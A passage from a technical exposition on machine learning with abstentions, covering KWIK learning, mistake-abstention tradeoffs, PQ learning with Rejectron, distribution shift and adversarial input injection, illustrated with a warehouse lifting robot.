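Builders who are unsure which class contains the true rule can run several KWIK learners at once. The combination abstains whenever a learner abstains or two learners disagree, and it discards any learner that the observed label proves wrong. Li and colleagues combine one learner that assumes the output is the distance from an unknown point on a line with another that assumes the output is a linear function of the input. If an input of 2 gives 2 and an input of 8 gives 4, the distance learner places the point at 4. For an input of 1, it predicts 3, while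 the linear learner predicts 5/3. The combination abstains, observes 3 and discards the linear learner. Without noise, the total number of abstentions is at most the sum of the learners' separate bounds plus the number of learners that the combination may have to discard.

### The price of never being wrong

Suppose a robot has $n$ on/off sensors, and a state is safe if certain sensors have certain readings, a rule called a conjunction. Li and colleagues point out that a KWIK learner may need to abstain at least on the order of $2^{n/2}$ times to learn a conjunction, while a learner that guesses makes at most $n+1$ mistakes. With 40 sensors, that is about a million abstentions, up to a constant factor, compared with at most 41 mistakes.

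The guessing learner starts with all $2n$ conditions, "on" and "off" for every sensor, and answers "unsafe" unless every condition on its list holds. The first safe state it sees eliminates half the list, and each later mistake eliminates at least one more.

The same difficulty appears in its simplest form in the previous section's search for one bad supplier among 1,000, where a KWIK learner may have to abstain 999 times to avoid a single mistake. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum use a class of this kind in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* to argue that very few problems have efficient solutions in the KWIK framework.

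For an agent that stays put both when it abstains and when it predicts danger, part of this gap comes only from how abstentions and mistakes are counted. The guessing learner with 40 sensors also keeps the robot out of the states on which a KWIK learner abstains, but it does so by calling them unsafe. Those predictions are nearly always right, so they don't count as mistakes. The guessing learner calls a state safe only when every condition that could matter holds, so all of its mistakes are false alarms. It can correct a false alarm only if someone tells it that the state was safe, because an agent that stays put will not discover this by itself.

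A robot that must never make a wrong prediction may have to abstain many times even when it is learning a simple threshold. Suppose the warehouse handles loads of 1,000 different weights. There are 1,001 possible thresholds, including the rules that every load is safe and that none is. An adversary can offer the lightest load, report that it was safe, and work upward one load at a time. The robot must abstain on all 1,000, because each new load could be the first unsafe one. A careful engineer would test the loads in the same order. If the robot instead always predicted with the majority of the thresholds still consistent with the reports, each mistake would eliminate at least half of them, so it would make at most nine mistakes.

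On a continuous scale the abstentions never end, as the earlier example of loads at 50, 55 and 52.5 kilograms showed. A margin around the true limit makes their number finite. If no load between 10 and 80 kilograms ever comes within half a kilogram of the limit, and the robot knows this, then each abstention moves one end of the undecided range by more than half a kilogram, and the robot abstains at most about 140 times. Sayedi and colleagues assume such a margin for linear separators in any number of dimensions. The assumption restricts which loads the adversary can choose, but no one can stop the warehouse's customers from sending loads closer to the limit.

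The robot's builders may do better by having it predict the strain on the gripper's motor instead of whether a lift will succeed. If strain rises in a straight line with weight, and the readings contain no noise, two readings at different weights determine the line, and the robot never needs to abstain on another load. Pass-or-fail results from the same two lifts would have left the outcome for almost all other loads uncertain.

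### Allowing a few mistakes

A single permitted mistake reduces the number of abstentions dramatically. In Sayedi and colleagues' algorithm, the surviving hypotheses vote on each input. If the minority has fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ votes, the learner answers with the majority, and otherwise it abstains. Each abstention before the first mistake eliminates at least $\sqrt{|H|}$ hypotheses, so there can be at most $\sqrt{|H|}$ of them. A mistake leaves only the minority, with fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ members, and the learner then switches to strict enumeration. In total it abstains at most $2\sqrt{|H|}$ times. With $k$ permitted mistakes, the same idea gives a bound of

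$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}.$$

Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg has to start on the first floor and climb one floor at a time, like the engineer with the loads. Someone with two eggs can find the floor in a 1,000-floor building with about 45 drops.

How many abstentions a particular class requires depends on its structure as well as its size. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, define a quantity that gives the exact worst case for any class, counting mistakes and abstentions together. For $N$ thresholds and $k$ permitted mistakes it is the largest $t$ for which

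$$\binom{t}{0}+\binom{t}{1}+\dots+\binom{t}{k+1}\ \le\ N.$$

For the 1,001 thresholds in the warehouse, the robot abstains at most 1,000 times if it may never err, 44 times if it may err once, 18 if twice and 12 if three times. On the continuous line, the worst-case number of abstentions stays infinite for every finite number of allowed mistakes $k$, so allowing mistakes cannot replace a margin.

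Sayedi and colleagues' general algorithm has to keep track of every hypothesis, which is impossible for large classes, but they also give fast algorithms for particular classes. Suppose there are $n$ warning lights, and a state is dangerous exactly when at least one of the lights that matter is on. The learner doesn't know in advance which lights matter. If a light it knows to matter is on, it answers "dangerous", and if it knows that every light that is on is irrelevant, it answers "safe". Otherwise, if exactly one light it is unsure about is on, it abstains, and the label shows whether that light matters. If two or more are on, it answers "dangerous", and a wrong answer shows that none of them matters. Every mistake is again a false alarm and rules out at least two lights, so with 20 lights the learner makes at most ten mistakes, compared with 20 for a learner that never abstains.

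All of these results assume that the learner sees the true label in every round, whether or not it abstained. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) point out this difference from the KWIK protocol in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that drops a crate, because the mistake is visible immediately, but less so for a robot that puts a crate on a shelf that collapses a week later. Permitting even one mistake also defeats the purpose of the guarantee if a single mistake can be catastrophic.

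### When no hypothesis is correct

The accuracy guarantee requires realizability, meaning that the true rule belongs to the learner's hypothesis class. Li and colleagues require the bound on abstentions to hold even when the true rule lies outside the class, although the answers may then be wrong. This is awkward for safety because a learner with the wrong class also stops abstaining.

Enumeration can detect a wrong class if the labels contradict every hypothesis. But once only one hypothesis remains, the learner answers every time and receives no more labels. Suppose the robot's thresholds come in steps of one kilogram, and it has learned that 40 kilograms is safe and 41 is not, so only one threshold is left. If the gripper crushes light boxes, as in the earlier example, the robot will keep crushing them, because the protocol gives it no label that could correct it.

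Even a few exceptions to an otherwise correct rule are costly. Zhang and Chaudhuri suppose that the truth differs from some hypothesis on at most $l$ inputs. They describe a class containing just one hypothesis for which a learner with fewer than $l$ permitted mistakes may have to abstain without limit. If $l = 1$ and the learner may not err at all, any input it hasn't seen could be the exception. If it may make at least $l$ mistakes, the worst case for a finite class is again bounded, at

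$$e\,(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1-l)}.$$

With 1,001 hypotheses, one exception and two permitted mistakes, that comes to at most 258 mistakes and abstentions.

For numerical predictions, the class may contain a hypothesis that is close to the truth everywhere but not exact. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) extends the framework to this case. According to Gangrade and colleagues, the learner must know a number $\Delta$ such that some hypothesis stays within $\Delta$ of the truth, and its answers may be wrong by slightly more than $2\Delta$. If motor strain departs from a straight line by up to 3 units, the robot's predictions may be off by about 6. Szita and Szepesvári also find that learning can become substantially slower, even for simple problems. A builder who sets $\Delta$ too low loses the guarantee, and the framework provides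 no way to find the right value.

Gangrade and colleagues instead allow for inputs on which abstaining is always the right response. They consider a finite class of $N$ rules, each of which may answer or abstain. They compare the learner with the best rule, meaning the one that abstains least often among those that make no mistakes over $T$ rounds. As in the KWIK protocol, the learner sees a label only when it abstains. When the rules consistent with the labels seen so far disagree, the learner abstains with a small probability $p$ to see the label, and otherwise gives an answer that one of them supports. It abstains about $pT$ times more than the best rule, and its number of mistakes is at most on the order of $N/p$, up to a logarithmic factor. Varying $p$ therefore gives any balance between roughly $T^{\mu}$ mistakes and $T^{1-\mu}$ extra abstentions, and no algorithm achieves a better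 combination of exponents.

In practice, this is a schedule of spot checks. The robot sometimes calls a person even when it has an answer, because otherwise it would never find out which of its rules are wrong. Between checks it acts on rules that may be wrong, so it loses the KWIK guarantee that every answer is accurate.

### How "I don't know" drives exploration

Li and colleagues developed KWIK learning for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The R-max algorithm (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) estimates these probabilities by counting. Until the agent has tried an action often enough in a state, the algorithm treats the result as unknown and plans as if the action led to the highest possible reward.

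If the best plan under these optimistic estimates avoids the unknown, it is close to optimal, because the alternatives looked no better even when their value was exaggerated. If the plan is instead likely to lead into the unknown, the agent goes there and collects an observation. The agent needs only a limited number of observations, so its policy is far from optimal on only a limited number of steps.

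Counting is a form of KWIK learning, with a separate coin for every combination of state, action and next state. For $n$ states and $m$ actions, Li and colleagues give a bound of

$$O\!\left(\frac{n^2m}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{nm}{\delta}\right)$$

abstentions. One visit provides a flip for every possible next state at once. With 100 states, four actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the coin bound therefore comes to about 715 visits for each of the 400 pairs of state and action, or 286,000 in all.

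KWIK-Rmax replaces the visit counts with any KWIK learner. Whenever the learner abstains, the planner assumes a transition to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. An agent whose learner generalizes across states can then explore far less than one that counts visits to each state separately. Walsh and colleagues tested agents that traded simulated stocks in three sectors for 250 steps, repeating each run 20 times. Agents that combined the new regression algorithm with optimism about unknown rewards learned fastest. An agent that learned each reward separately took far longer, and one that used ordinary regression and occasionally acted at random failed to find the correct model.

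In all of these algorithms, when the learner abstains from predicting an action's outcome, the agent still takes the action and gets the label by observing the outcome.

### What changes when the agent stays away

An agent that refuses to act in unknown states plans as if the unknown led to the worst outcome instead of the best. On the three paths, such an agent takes the middle path first, recognizes that it doesn't know the cost of $[0,0,1]$, and therefore avoids the top path. Its cost stays at 13 per trip forever, the same as for the agent that guessed the wrong weights. Its only advantage is that it could tell a supervisor which edge it needs to know about.

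The bound on abstentions no longer holds after this change. Enumeration abstains at most $|H|-1$ times because each label it receives after abstaining eliminates at least one hypothesis. If the lifting robot declines a 50-kilogram crate and nobody lifts it, no thresholds are eliminated, so the robot will decline the same crate every morning. Its answers about other crates are still accurate. A mentor can restore the bound by supplying the missing labels, and an engineer can do so by testing the crate on a rig, but then someone other than the robot has to do the exploring.

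Whether exploring is worth the risk depends on facts outside the KWIK framework. If weights can't be negative, the observations on the middle path imply that $[0,0,1]$ costs between 0 and 2, so the top path costs between 12 and 16. Trying it once costs at most 3 more than the middle path and may save 1 on every later trip. If weights can be negative, the observations put no upper limit on the top path's cost. A single trip could then be ruinous, even though the theorem still guarantees at most three suboptimal trips.

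R-max has the same limitation on a larger scale. Its theorem bounds the number of suboptimal steps but not the harm any of them can do. If one of the 400 state-action pairs is driving off the edge of the loading dock, the optimistic agent has a reason to try it, and the first attempt leaves the robot too damaged to make the other 714. The count of suboptimal steps then stops rising, because the agent's policy is compared with the best one available from its current state, and every policy is equally good once the robot is broken.

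The accuracy guarantee is more useful to a cautious agent. Suppose the robot acts only when a KWIK learner predicts that the probability of an accident is zero. If the hypothesis class contains the truth, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the robot never takes an action whose true risk exceeds $\varepsilon$. This holds for any sequence of states, including one produced by the robot's own actions, and it doesn't require the robot to explore.

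But $\varepsilon$ applies to each step separately. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a task of 100 steps could end in an accident 63 percent of the time. Keeping the risk for the whole task below 1 percent means using an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0001, and the coin bound then requires 184 million observations of each action. That is more than necessary when accidents are rare, but being 95 percent confident that an action's risk is below 0.0001 still requires observing the action about 30,000 times without an accident.

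## Abstaining under arbitrary shift with unlabeled test data

A KWIK learner needs someone to supply a label when it abstains. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2020 that a learner can do without those labels if it first sees a batch of unlabeled inputs from where it will work. Suppose an engineer has recorded how the warehouse robot's lifts went for its old customers, and a new customer's crates are waiting in the yard. The robot can weigh these crates and read their shipping labels, but nobody has tried to lift them. From this information, the robot can learn which of its uncertainties matter for this customer, but not which crates are safe.

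### What PQ learning bounds

In PQ learning, the learner receives labeled examples from a training distribution $P$ and unlabeled examples from a test distribution $Q$, which may be any distribution at all. It produces a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which it answers, and it abstains everywhere else. If $f$ is the true rule, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the result must satisfy

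$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x)\ \text{and}\ x\in S]\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S]\le\varepsilon.$$

The first condition limits errors on $Q$ and the second limits false abstentions. The definition doesn't limit abstentions on $Q$, because the training data may leave all of the new customer's crates undecided.

The second condition does, however, imply a limit on abstentions under $Q$ that depends on how far the two distributions differ:

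$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[x\notin S]\ \le\ \Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S]+|P-Q|_{TV}.$$

The last term is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The inequality holds because we can draw an input from $P$ and change it with probability $|P-Q|_{TV}$ so that the result follows $Q$. The learner abstains on the result only if it would have abstained on the original input or the input changed.

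This limit can be far too pessimistic. In an example by Goldwasser and colleagues, a learner trains on 100 equally common species of mushroom and is tested on ten equally common species, nine familiar and one new. The total variation distance is 0.91, so the inequality allows abstention on 91 percent of the test mushrooms even if the learner never abstains on $P$. But a learner that never abstains on $P$ answers on all nine familiar species, so it abstains on at most 10 percent of the test mushrooms.

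### How Rejectron chooses where to abstain

The algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, Rejectron, takes $n$ labeled training inputs, $n$ unlabeled test inputs and a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

1. It fits a classifier $h$ that makes no errors on the training data.
2. It searches the hypothesis class for a rival that agrees with $h$ on every training input and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
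3. If even the best rival disagrees with $h$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test batch, it stops.
4. Otherwise it abstains on every input where $h$ and the rival differ, and returns to step 2.

Each repetition removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ of them.

Suppose at most one of 1,000 suppliers ships crates with weak handles. In training, the robot has lifted 10,000 crates from 600 suppliers and found no weak handles, so it adopts the rule that every supplier is sound. For each of the 400 untried suppliers, there is a rival rule under which that supplier is the bad one. In a batch of 10,000 new crates, one untried supplier accounts for 3,000, another for 1,500, and no other for more than 50. With $\varepsilon$ at 10 percent, Rejectron abstains on the first supplier, then on the second, and then stops. The robot lifts everything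 else, and if the bad supplier is among those it accepts, at most 50 lifts fail. The strict agreement rule would have abstained on all 400 untried suppliers.

The same check defeats the spammer who finds one image that $h$ misclassifies and sends it repeatedly. The true rule is a rival that agrees with $h$ on the training data but disagrees with it on every copy. If the copies make up more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, Rejectron can't stop until it abstains on enough of them.

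This observation is also the first half of the proof. If $h$ were wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs it still answers, the true rule would be a good enough rival for the algorithm to continue. So when the algorithm stops, the error of $h$ on the batch is at most $\varepsilon$ with certainty.

The second half concerns false abstentions. Rejectron never abstains on a training input, because every rival agrees with $h$ on all of them. It could still abstain on many fresh inputs from $P$, but only if its abstention region happened to miss all $n$ training inputs. For a region that contains a fraction $a$ of $n$ fresh inputs, the chance of this is at most $2^{-an}$. Since $h$ and at most $1/\varepsilon$ rivals determine the region, a class of VC dimension $d$ can produce at most $(2n)^{d(1/\varepsilon+1)}$ different regions on the $2n$ inputs. Adding up the chances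 gives a bound on false abstentions of about

$$\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{\varepsilon\,n}.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means fewer errors but allows more rivals, which leads to more false abstentions. The two bounds are equal when $\varepsilon$ is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

A variant called URejectron ignores the training labels. It looks for two hypotheses that agree on all training inputs and disagree on many test inputs, and abstains where they differ. Builders can combine it with a classifier trained separately, including one with more than two possible answers. However, it may abstain unnecessarily, because both hypotheses can contradict the labels it ignored. Its searches are also computationally harder.

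### How many examples the guarantee needs

For future inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, Rejectron abstains on at most a fraction $\varepsilon^*$ of $P$ and errs on at most $2\varepsilon^*$ of $Q$, where

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 100{,}000$, the formula gives about 10 percent abstention on $P$ and 20 percent error on $Q$. Reducing these to 1 percent and 2 percent requires about 14 million labeled examples and as many unlabeled ones under the formula. When training and test distributions match, a standard bound for a learner that always answers gives an expected error of about 0.35 percent after 100,000 examples.

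The guarantee is somewhat better for the test batch itself. With the same $d$, $\delta$ and $n$, both figures are at most 6 percent, even if an adversary who knows the true rule, the classifier and the algorithm replaces any number of the test inputs. The bound on abstentions then applies to the original test inputs.

Part of the gap between $\sqrt{d/n}$ and the usual $d/n$ is unavoidable. Suppose 160,000 suppliers are equally common in training, only one ships weak handles, and the robot has 20,000 labeled crates. The new customer buys equally from 400 of these suppliers, including the bad one. About 353 of the 400 are missing from the training data. If the robot abstains on those 353, it abstains on 0.22 percent of $P$. If it calls them all sound, its expected error on $Q$ is also 0.22 percent, because the bad supplier is probably among them and ships one in 400 of the customer's crates.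 More unlabeled crates wouldn't help, because the robot would face the same choice even if it knew both distributions exactly. With no shift, calling every supplier sound would be wrong for only one crate in 160,000.

Goldwasser and colleagues use this construction to prove that for every $d$ there is a class on which any learner's errors and false abstentions add up to at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$. The constant is small. With $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, their proof gives a lower bound of about 0.09 percent for the sum, while the upper bound is 30 percent. The theorems therefore determine how fast errors and false abstentions fall as data accumulate, but not how many examples a given robot needs.

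### An experiment with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified URejectron on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 examples of eight lowercase letters and built two test sets of 48,000 examples each. Half of each set was ordinary lowercase letters. The other half of the natural set was the same eight letters in uppercase. For the other half of the adversarial set, they took one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, changing a single pixel in each copy by at most 4 steps out of 256.

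The simplified method has only one round. It trains a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, and abstains on inputs that look too much like test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues tried it with a random forest and a small neural network. Without abstaining, the random forest misclassified 3.6 percent of ordinary letters and the neural network misclassified 1.3 percent. On both test sets, some threshold gave few false abstentions and few errors.

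The comparison was SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain but sees no test inputs. On the natural set it did very well, abstaining on 46 percent of the letters and misreading 0.8 percent of those it answered. On the adversarial set it abstained on only 24 percent, and its reported error was 77 percent. That is too high to be an average over the whole set, half of which was ordinary letters, so it is presumably the error on the altered half.

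The experiment supports the idea of comparing training and test inputs, but it doesn't test Rejectron's theorem. The one-round method has no proof, and the altered letters were easy to detect as a group because there were thousands of copies of each. Choosing the threshold is also harder in practice because builders can't measure errors on $Q$ without labels, although they can measure false abstentions on spare training data.

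### Few errors overall, but many per action

PQ learning bounds the joint error, which is the probability that the learner both answers and is wrong. For an agent, selective error usually matters more, and it equals the joint error divided by coverage on $Q$. If a robot abstains on 90 percent of the new crates and its joint error is 2 percent, one in five of its lifts fails. Under the 20 percent bound from the earlier example, a robot that acts on a fifth of the crates or fewer could fail every lift without violating the theorem.

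The builders can measure coverage on $Q$ without labels by counting how often the robot would act on the new batch. They can then divide the error bound by that fraction and keep the robot switched off if the result is too high. But when coverage is low, a useful bound requires a very large number of labeled examples. To keep selective error below 1 percent at 10 percent coverage, the joint error must be below 0.1 percent. With $d = 10$ and 95 percent confidence, the theorem then requires about 7.5 billion labeled examples.

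The need for a batch is another obstacle. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some classes require on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ training inputs and as many test inputs. They suggest that a website could run such a filter once a day and take down offensive images afterwards. A robot can't undo a lift, so it would have to observe many crates before lifting its first. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies an online counterpart of PQ learning, in which inputs arrive one at a time.

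An agent's own behavior can also make the batch out of date. Suppose builders record the states that a robot reaches under its present policy, run Rejectron on them and install the result. The robot now calls for help in places where it used to act, so it reaches different states, which the theorem doesn't cover. If the builders can sample from several possible test distributions in advance, they can mix the samples into one batch and bound the errors on each distribution. With four distributions, keeping the original guarantee for all of them requires a tolerance five times smaller and so roughly 25 times as many examples. Goel, Pei and Wang's work on stopping partway through a task deals with whole trajectories instead.

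### When no rule fits perfectly

The basic theorem assumes realizability and that the true rule stays the same in training and use. If the warehouse installs a weaker gripper, loads that used to be safe become unsafe, and a batch of unlabeled weights does not reveal the change.

A small share of wrong records can lead to a much larger share of errors or abstentions. Suppose ten suppliers each provide 1 percent of the old crates. An engineer recorded all of these crates as sound, but one of the ten suppliers ships weak handles. The best rule marks only that supplier's crates as weak, so it contradicts only 1 percent of the records and never errs in use. The new customer buys equally from the same ten suppliers. If the robot calls all the crates sound, it errs on 10 percent of the new ones, and if it abstains on all ten suppliers, it abstains on 10 percent of the old crates.

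In general, if the best rule may have an error of up to $\eta$ on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that its expected errors and false abstentions add up to less than $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. For $\eta$ of 1 percent, that is 3.5 percent, and more data can't reduce it. A version of Rejectron designed for this case has much weaker guarantees. Even with unlimited data, its bounds are

$$\text{error on } Q\le 2\sqrt{2\eta}+2\eta,\qquad \text{abstention on } P\le 4\sqrt{2\eta},$$

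which come to about 30 and 57 percent for the same $\eta$. The builders must also know $\eta$ in advance.

Random recording errors are easier to handle, because a learner with enough extra data can clean up the labels before running Rejectron. But the amount of extra data used in the proof grows in proportion to $dn^2/\delta^2$. With $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 100{,}000$, this amounts to tens of trillions of examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

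Unlabeled data don't fix a hypothesis class that is missing the true rule either. In the example of the gripper that crushes light boxes, no threshold both fits the training data and marks those boxes unsafe, so Rejectron lets the robot lift a whole batch of them. The one-round method from the letters experiment might do better here, since a classifier could distinguish the new weights, which are all unusually light, from the training weights. But the method would abstain just as readily on new inputs that are harmless, and there is no proof of its advantage.

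### Paying a fixed price for each abstention

Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade returned to Chow's idea of assigning a loss to abstaining in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*. An error has a loss of 1, an abstention has a loss of $c$, and the learner tries to minimize its average loss on the test inputs. It fits $h$ as before, then chooses where to abstain so that the highest loss implied by any hypothesis in the version space is as low as possible. The learner can do this from the data it has, without knowing $P$, $Q$ or the true rule.

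The expected loss is then at most

$$c\,|P-Q|_{TV}+\frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}.$$

To see why, suppose someone turns a natural test set from $P$ into the actual one by changing as few inputs as possible. Abstaining on exactly the changed inputs would add $c$ to the loss for each one, and the remaining inputs would be as easy as those without any shift. The learner doesn't know which inputs changed, but abstaining on exactly those inputs is one of the options it compares, so the worst-case loss of the option it picks is no higher. The argument also works if an adversary makes the changes.

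With the earlier losses of 100 for a failed lift and 2 for a call, $c$ is 0.02. If $d = 10$, $n = 100{,}000$ and the total variation distance is 0.1, the bound is about 0.56 per crate, compared with 2 for calling a person every time. If old and new loads don't overlap at all, the bound rises to 2.36, which is worse than always calling.

This formula overestimates the loss from a shift toward familiar inputs. If half the old customers leave and the rest order twice as much, the total variation distance is 0.5, but no load is more than twice as likely as before. A refined version of the bound then drops the term for abstaining and doubles the second term.

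The second term shrinks like $d/n$, as in ordinary learning, even though PQ learning can't do better than $\sqrt{d/n}$. The difference comes from inputs that are common in $Q$ and rare in $P$, such as the 353 missing suppliers. A PQ learner has to answer on almost all of $P$, so it must account for how many old crates those suppliers sent. A learner with a fixed penalty for abstaining only compares the penalty on the new crates with the loss from being wrong about them.

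But the single loss figure doesn't show the mix of errors and abstentions. A loss of 2 per crate could come from a robot that always calls, or from one that never calls and drops one crate in 50. PQ learning's two separate bounds are more useful to builders who can't assign a loss to a failure, or who need a limit on failures alone.

### Whether a computer can run these algorithms

Rejectron must repeatedly find the rule with the fewest errors on a data set that may have no perfect fit. This problem is NP-hard even for simple classes. In practice, builders would use an ordinary training method and hope that it finds a good rival. If the method misses one, Rejectron stops too early and its error bound no longer applies.

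*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces this step with an easier one. Its algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first separates the inputs that $h$ labels safe from those it labels unsafe. Within each slice, it trains classifiers to distinguish test inputs from training inputs and abstains on those they flag as clearly coming from the test set. The classifiers may miss many test inputs but must almost never flag a training input that $h$ labels correctly. Theorists call this one-sided task reliable learning.

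The slicing is essential. Suppose each hypothesis is a line through the origin, the training inputs are two opposite points $u$ and $-u$, and the test set adds another opposite pair, $v$ and $-v$. The learner should abstain on the new pair because the old pair's labels don't determine the new pair's labels. No line through the origin can separate the new pair from the old, because any such line puts $v$ and $-v$ on opposite sides. After slicing, each half contains one old point and one new point, and a line can separate them.

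Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that any efficient PQ learner yields an efficient reliable learner. Some classes are easy to learn reliably, such as parity rules, which depend on whether an odd number of certain sensors are on. The learner can abstain unless an input is a combination of its training inputs, much as the KWIK learner worked out the cost of one edge from two others. Conjunctions look harder, because an efficient PQ learner for them would also learn any rule that joins several conjunctions with "or", a problem that had been open since Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper on learning theory. A robot whose safety rule is a conjunction of sensor readings may therefore need a manageable number of examples but an impractical amount of computation.

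### Deciding on a whole test set at once

A learner can also make one decision about the whole test set. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) requires the learner either to abstain on the entire set or to provide a classifier with error at most $\varepsilon$ on $Q$. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, the learner must, with high probability, provide the classifier. When it does, coverage is 100 percent, so joint error and selective error are equal. This setting suits deciding whether to install the robot in a new warehouse at all.

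One method compares simple statistics of the training and test sets, such as averages, variances and correlations between sensor readings, up to some level of complexity. The learner abstains if they differ. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of similar complexity to the training data and classifies inputs by the polynomial's sign. Another method estimates the true linear separator precisely enough that few training inputs are in doubt, then counts how many test inputs are in doubt. This method runs in polynomial time when the training distribution is Gaussian and the separator passes through the origin.

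Imperfect rules cause less damage here than in PQ learning. If some hypothesis has errors on $P$ and $Q$ that add up to $\lambda$, Klivans and colleagues can keep the error on $Q$ near a constant multiple of $\lambda$ for many classes, whereas the loss in PQ learning may be on the order of $\sqrt{\lambda}$. In the example with ten suppliers and false records, the learner can notice that the new customer's suppliers are distributed differently and abstain on everything. But because the definition guarantees action only when the distribution has not changed, one unfamiliar supplier may keep the robot out of a warehouse where it could safely handle most of the crates.

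Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that deciding whether to abstain on a whole test set is as hard as deciding input by input, up to polynomial factors, provided the learner has to work for every training distribution. One direction is simple, because a PQ learner can abstain on the whole set whenever it would abstain on too many of its inputs. For the other direction, they start from a learner that judges whole sets. If it accepts the test set, its classifier can answer on every input.

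If the learner abstains, its decision helps distinguish test inputs from training inputs. Take a set of $m$ training inputs, which the learner usually accepts, and replace them with test inputs one at a time. The learner often abstains on the final set, so at least one replacement must have lowered its chance of accepting by at least $1/m$ of the total drop. Putting any single input in that position and checking whether the learner accepts gives a weak test of whether the input came from $P$ or $Q$.

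The reduction combines many of these weak tests to sort inputs into regions. In regions where the original learner accepts, the combined learner uses the original learner's classifier for that region. It abstains in regions that contain almost only test inputs. In regions that contain almost only training inputs, it can give any answer, because few test inputs fall there. The construction is far from practical because its number of levels grows like $m^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is more than 400 million for $m = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ of 1 percent.

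The equivalence matters mainly because the evidence that PQ learning is computationally hard for linear separators now also applies to decisions about whole test sets, even if a margin keeps all inputs away from the boundary. Efficient algorithms therefore need either a well-behaved training distribution or more help. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) takes the first approach and gives a PQ learner for training distributions that limit how strongly rare, extreme inputs can affect averages.

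Klivans and colleagues take the second by letting the learner choose which inputs to have labeled. For linear separators, it can then estimate the boundary very precisely and answer only on inputs far enough from it that the remaining uncertainty can't change the answer. If too many training inputs lie close to the boundary, the learner rescales the data to spread them out and repeats the process on those it hasn't yet covered. This works efficiently for any $P$ and $Q$, and the learner decides where to abstain before it sees any test inputs. A robot could learn this way if an engineer used a rig to test the loads it chose, and it wouldn't have to wait for a batch of the new customer's crates.

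## Adversarial inputs mixed into a data stream

A robot that handles crates as they arrive can't inspect them as a batch beforehand. Its training set may also be untrustworthy, because any of its past crates could have come from someone trying to mislead it. In 2023, Goel and colleagues proposed a model of this situation in which an adversary may insert any number of its own inputs into a stream of random ones. The model lies between ordinary random sampling and the fully adversarial sequences of KWIK learning.

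### The injection model

Before the stream starts, the adversary picks a clean distribution and a true rule from the hypothesis class. Each of the $T$ rounds then has the same steps:

1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input, without seeing the clean input it would replace.
2. If it injects, it may choose any input at all. Otherwise, the input is an independent draw from the clean distribution.
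3. The learner predicts or abstains.
4. The learner sees the true label, but not whether the input was clean or injected.

Mistakes count against the agent in every round, but abstentions count only when the input is clean, meaning the adversary did not inject it. An abstention on a clean input is called a false abstention.

An attacker can send the robot any crate but can't fake the result of lifting it, so the labels are always true. An injected crate can still cause a mistake now or distort what the robot learns for later.

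Blanchard and colleagues give an example in which these penalties are realistic. A processor can guess which way a program will branch and start work early, or it can wait until the condition is known. The result is correct either way. A wrong guess wastes work, while waiting only gives up a speedup that nobody needs on inputs an attacker wrote.

### Why a finite VC dimension is enough

Thresholds on a line have a VC dimension of 1, but an adversary who picks every load can force endless mistakes or abstentions by staying inside the undecided range. In the injection model, the lifting robot makes no mistakes if it abstains throughout that range, and its abstentions on injected loads don't count.

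Clean loads sometimes fall in the gap too, but the $i$-th one does so with probability at most $2/i$, as in ordinary random sampling. Injected loads can't raise this probability, because their true labels only narrow the gap. Over a million rounds, the robot makes at most about 28 false abstentions on average, and this bound grows like $2\log T$ with the number of rounds $T$. An adversary that reacts to earlier loads can't raise the bound, because it controls when clean loads arrive but not what they weigh.

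This strict rule fails for many other classes with a finite VC dimension. Goel and colleagues explain the difference with the star number, the largest number $s$ of inputs for which the class contains a base rule and, for each input, another rule that differs from the base rule on that input but agrees with it on the others. The strict rule makes at most about $s\log T$ false abstentions. The star number is 2 for thresholds, 1,000 for the problem where at most one of 1,000 suppliers ships weak handles, and infinite for intervals on a line. When it is infinite, false abstentions can grow in proportion to $T$.

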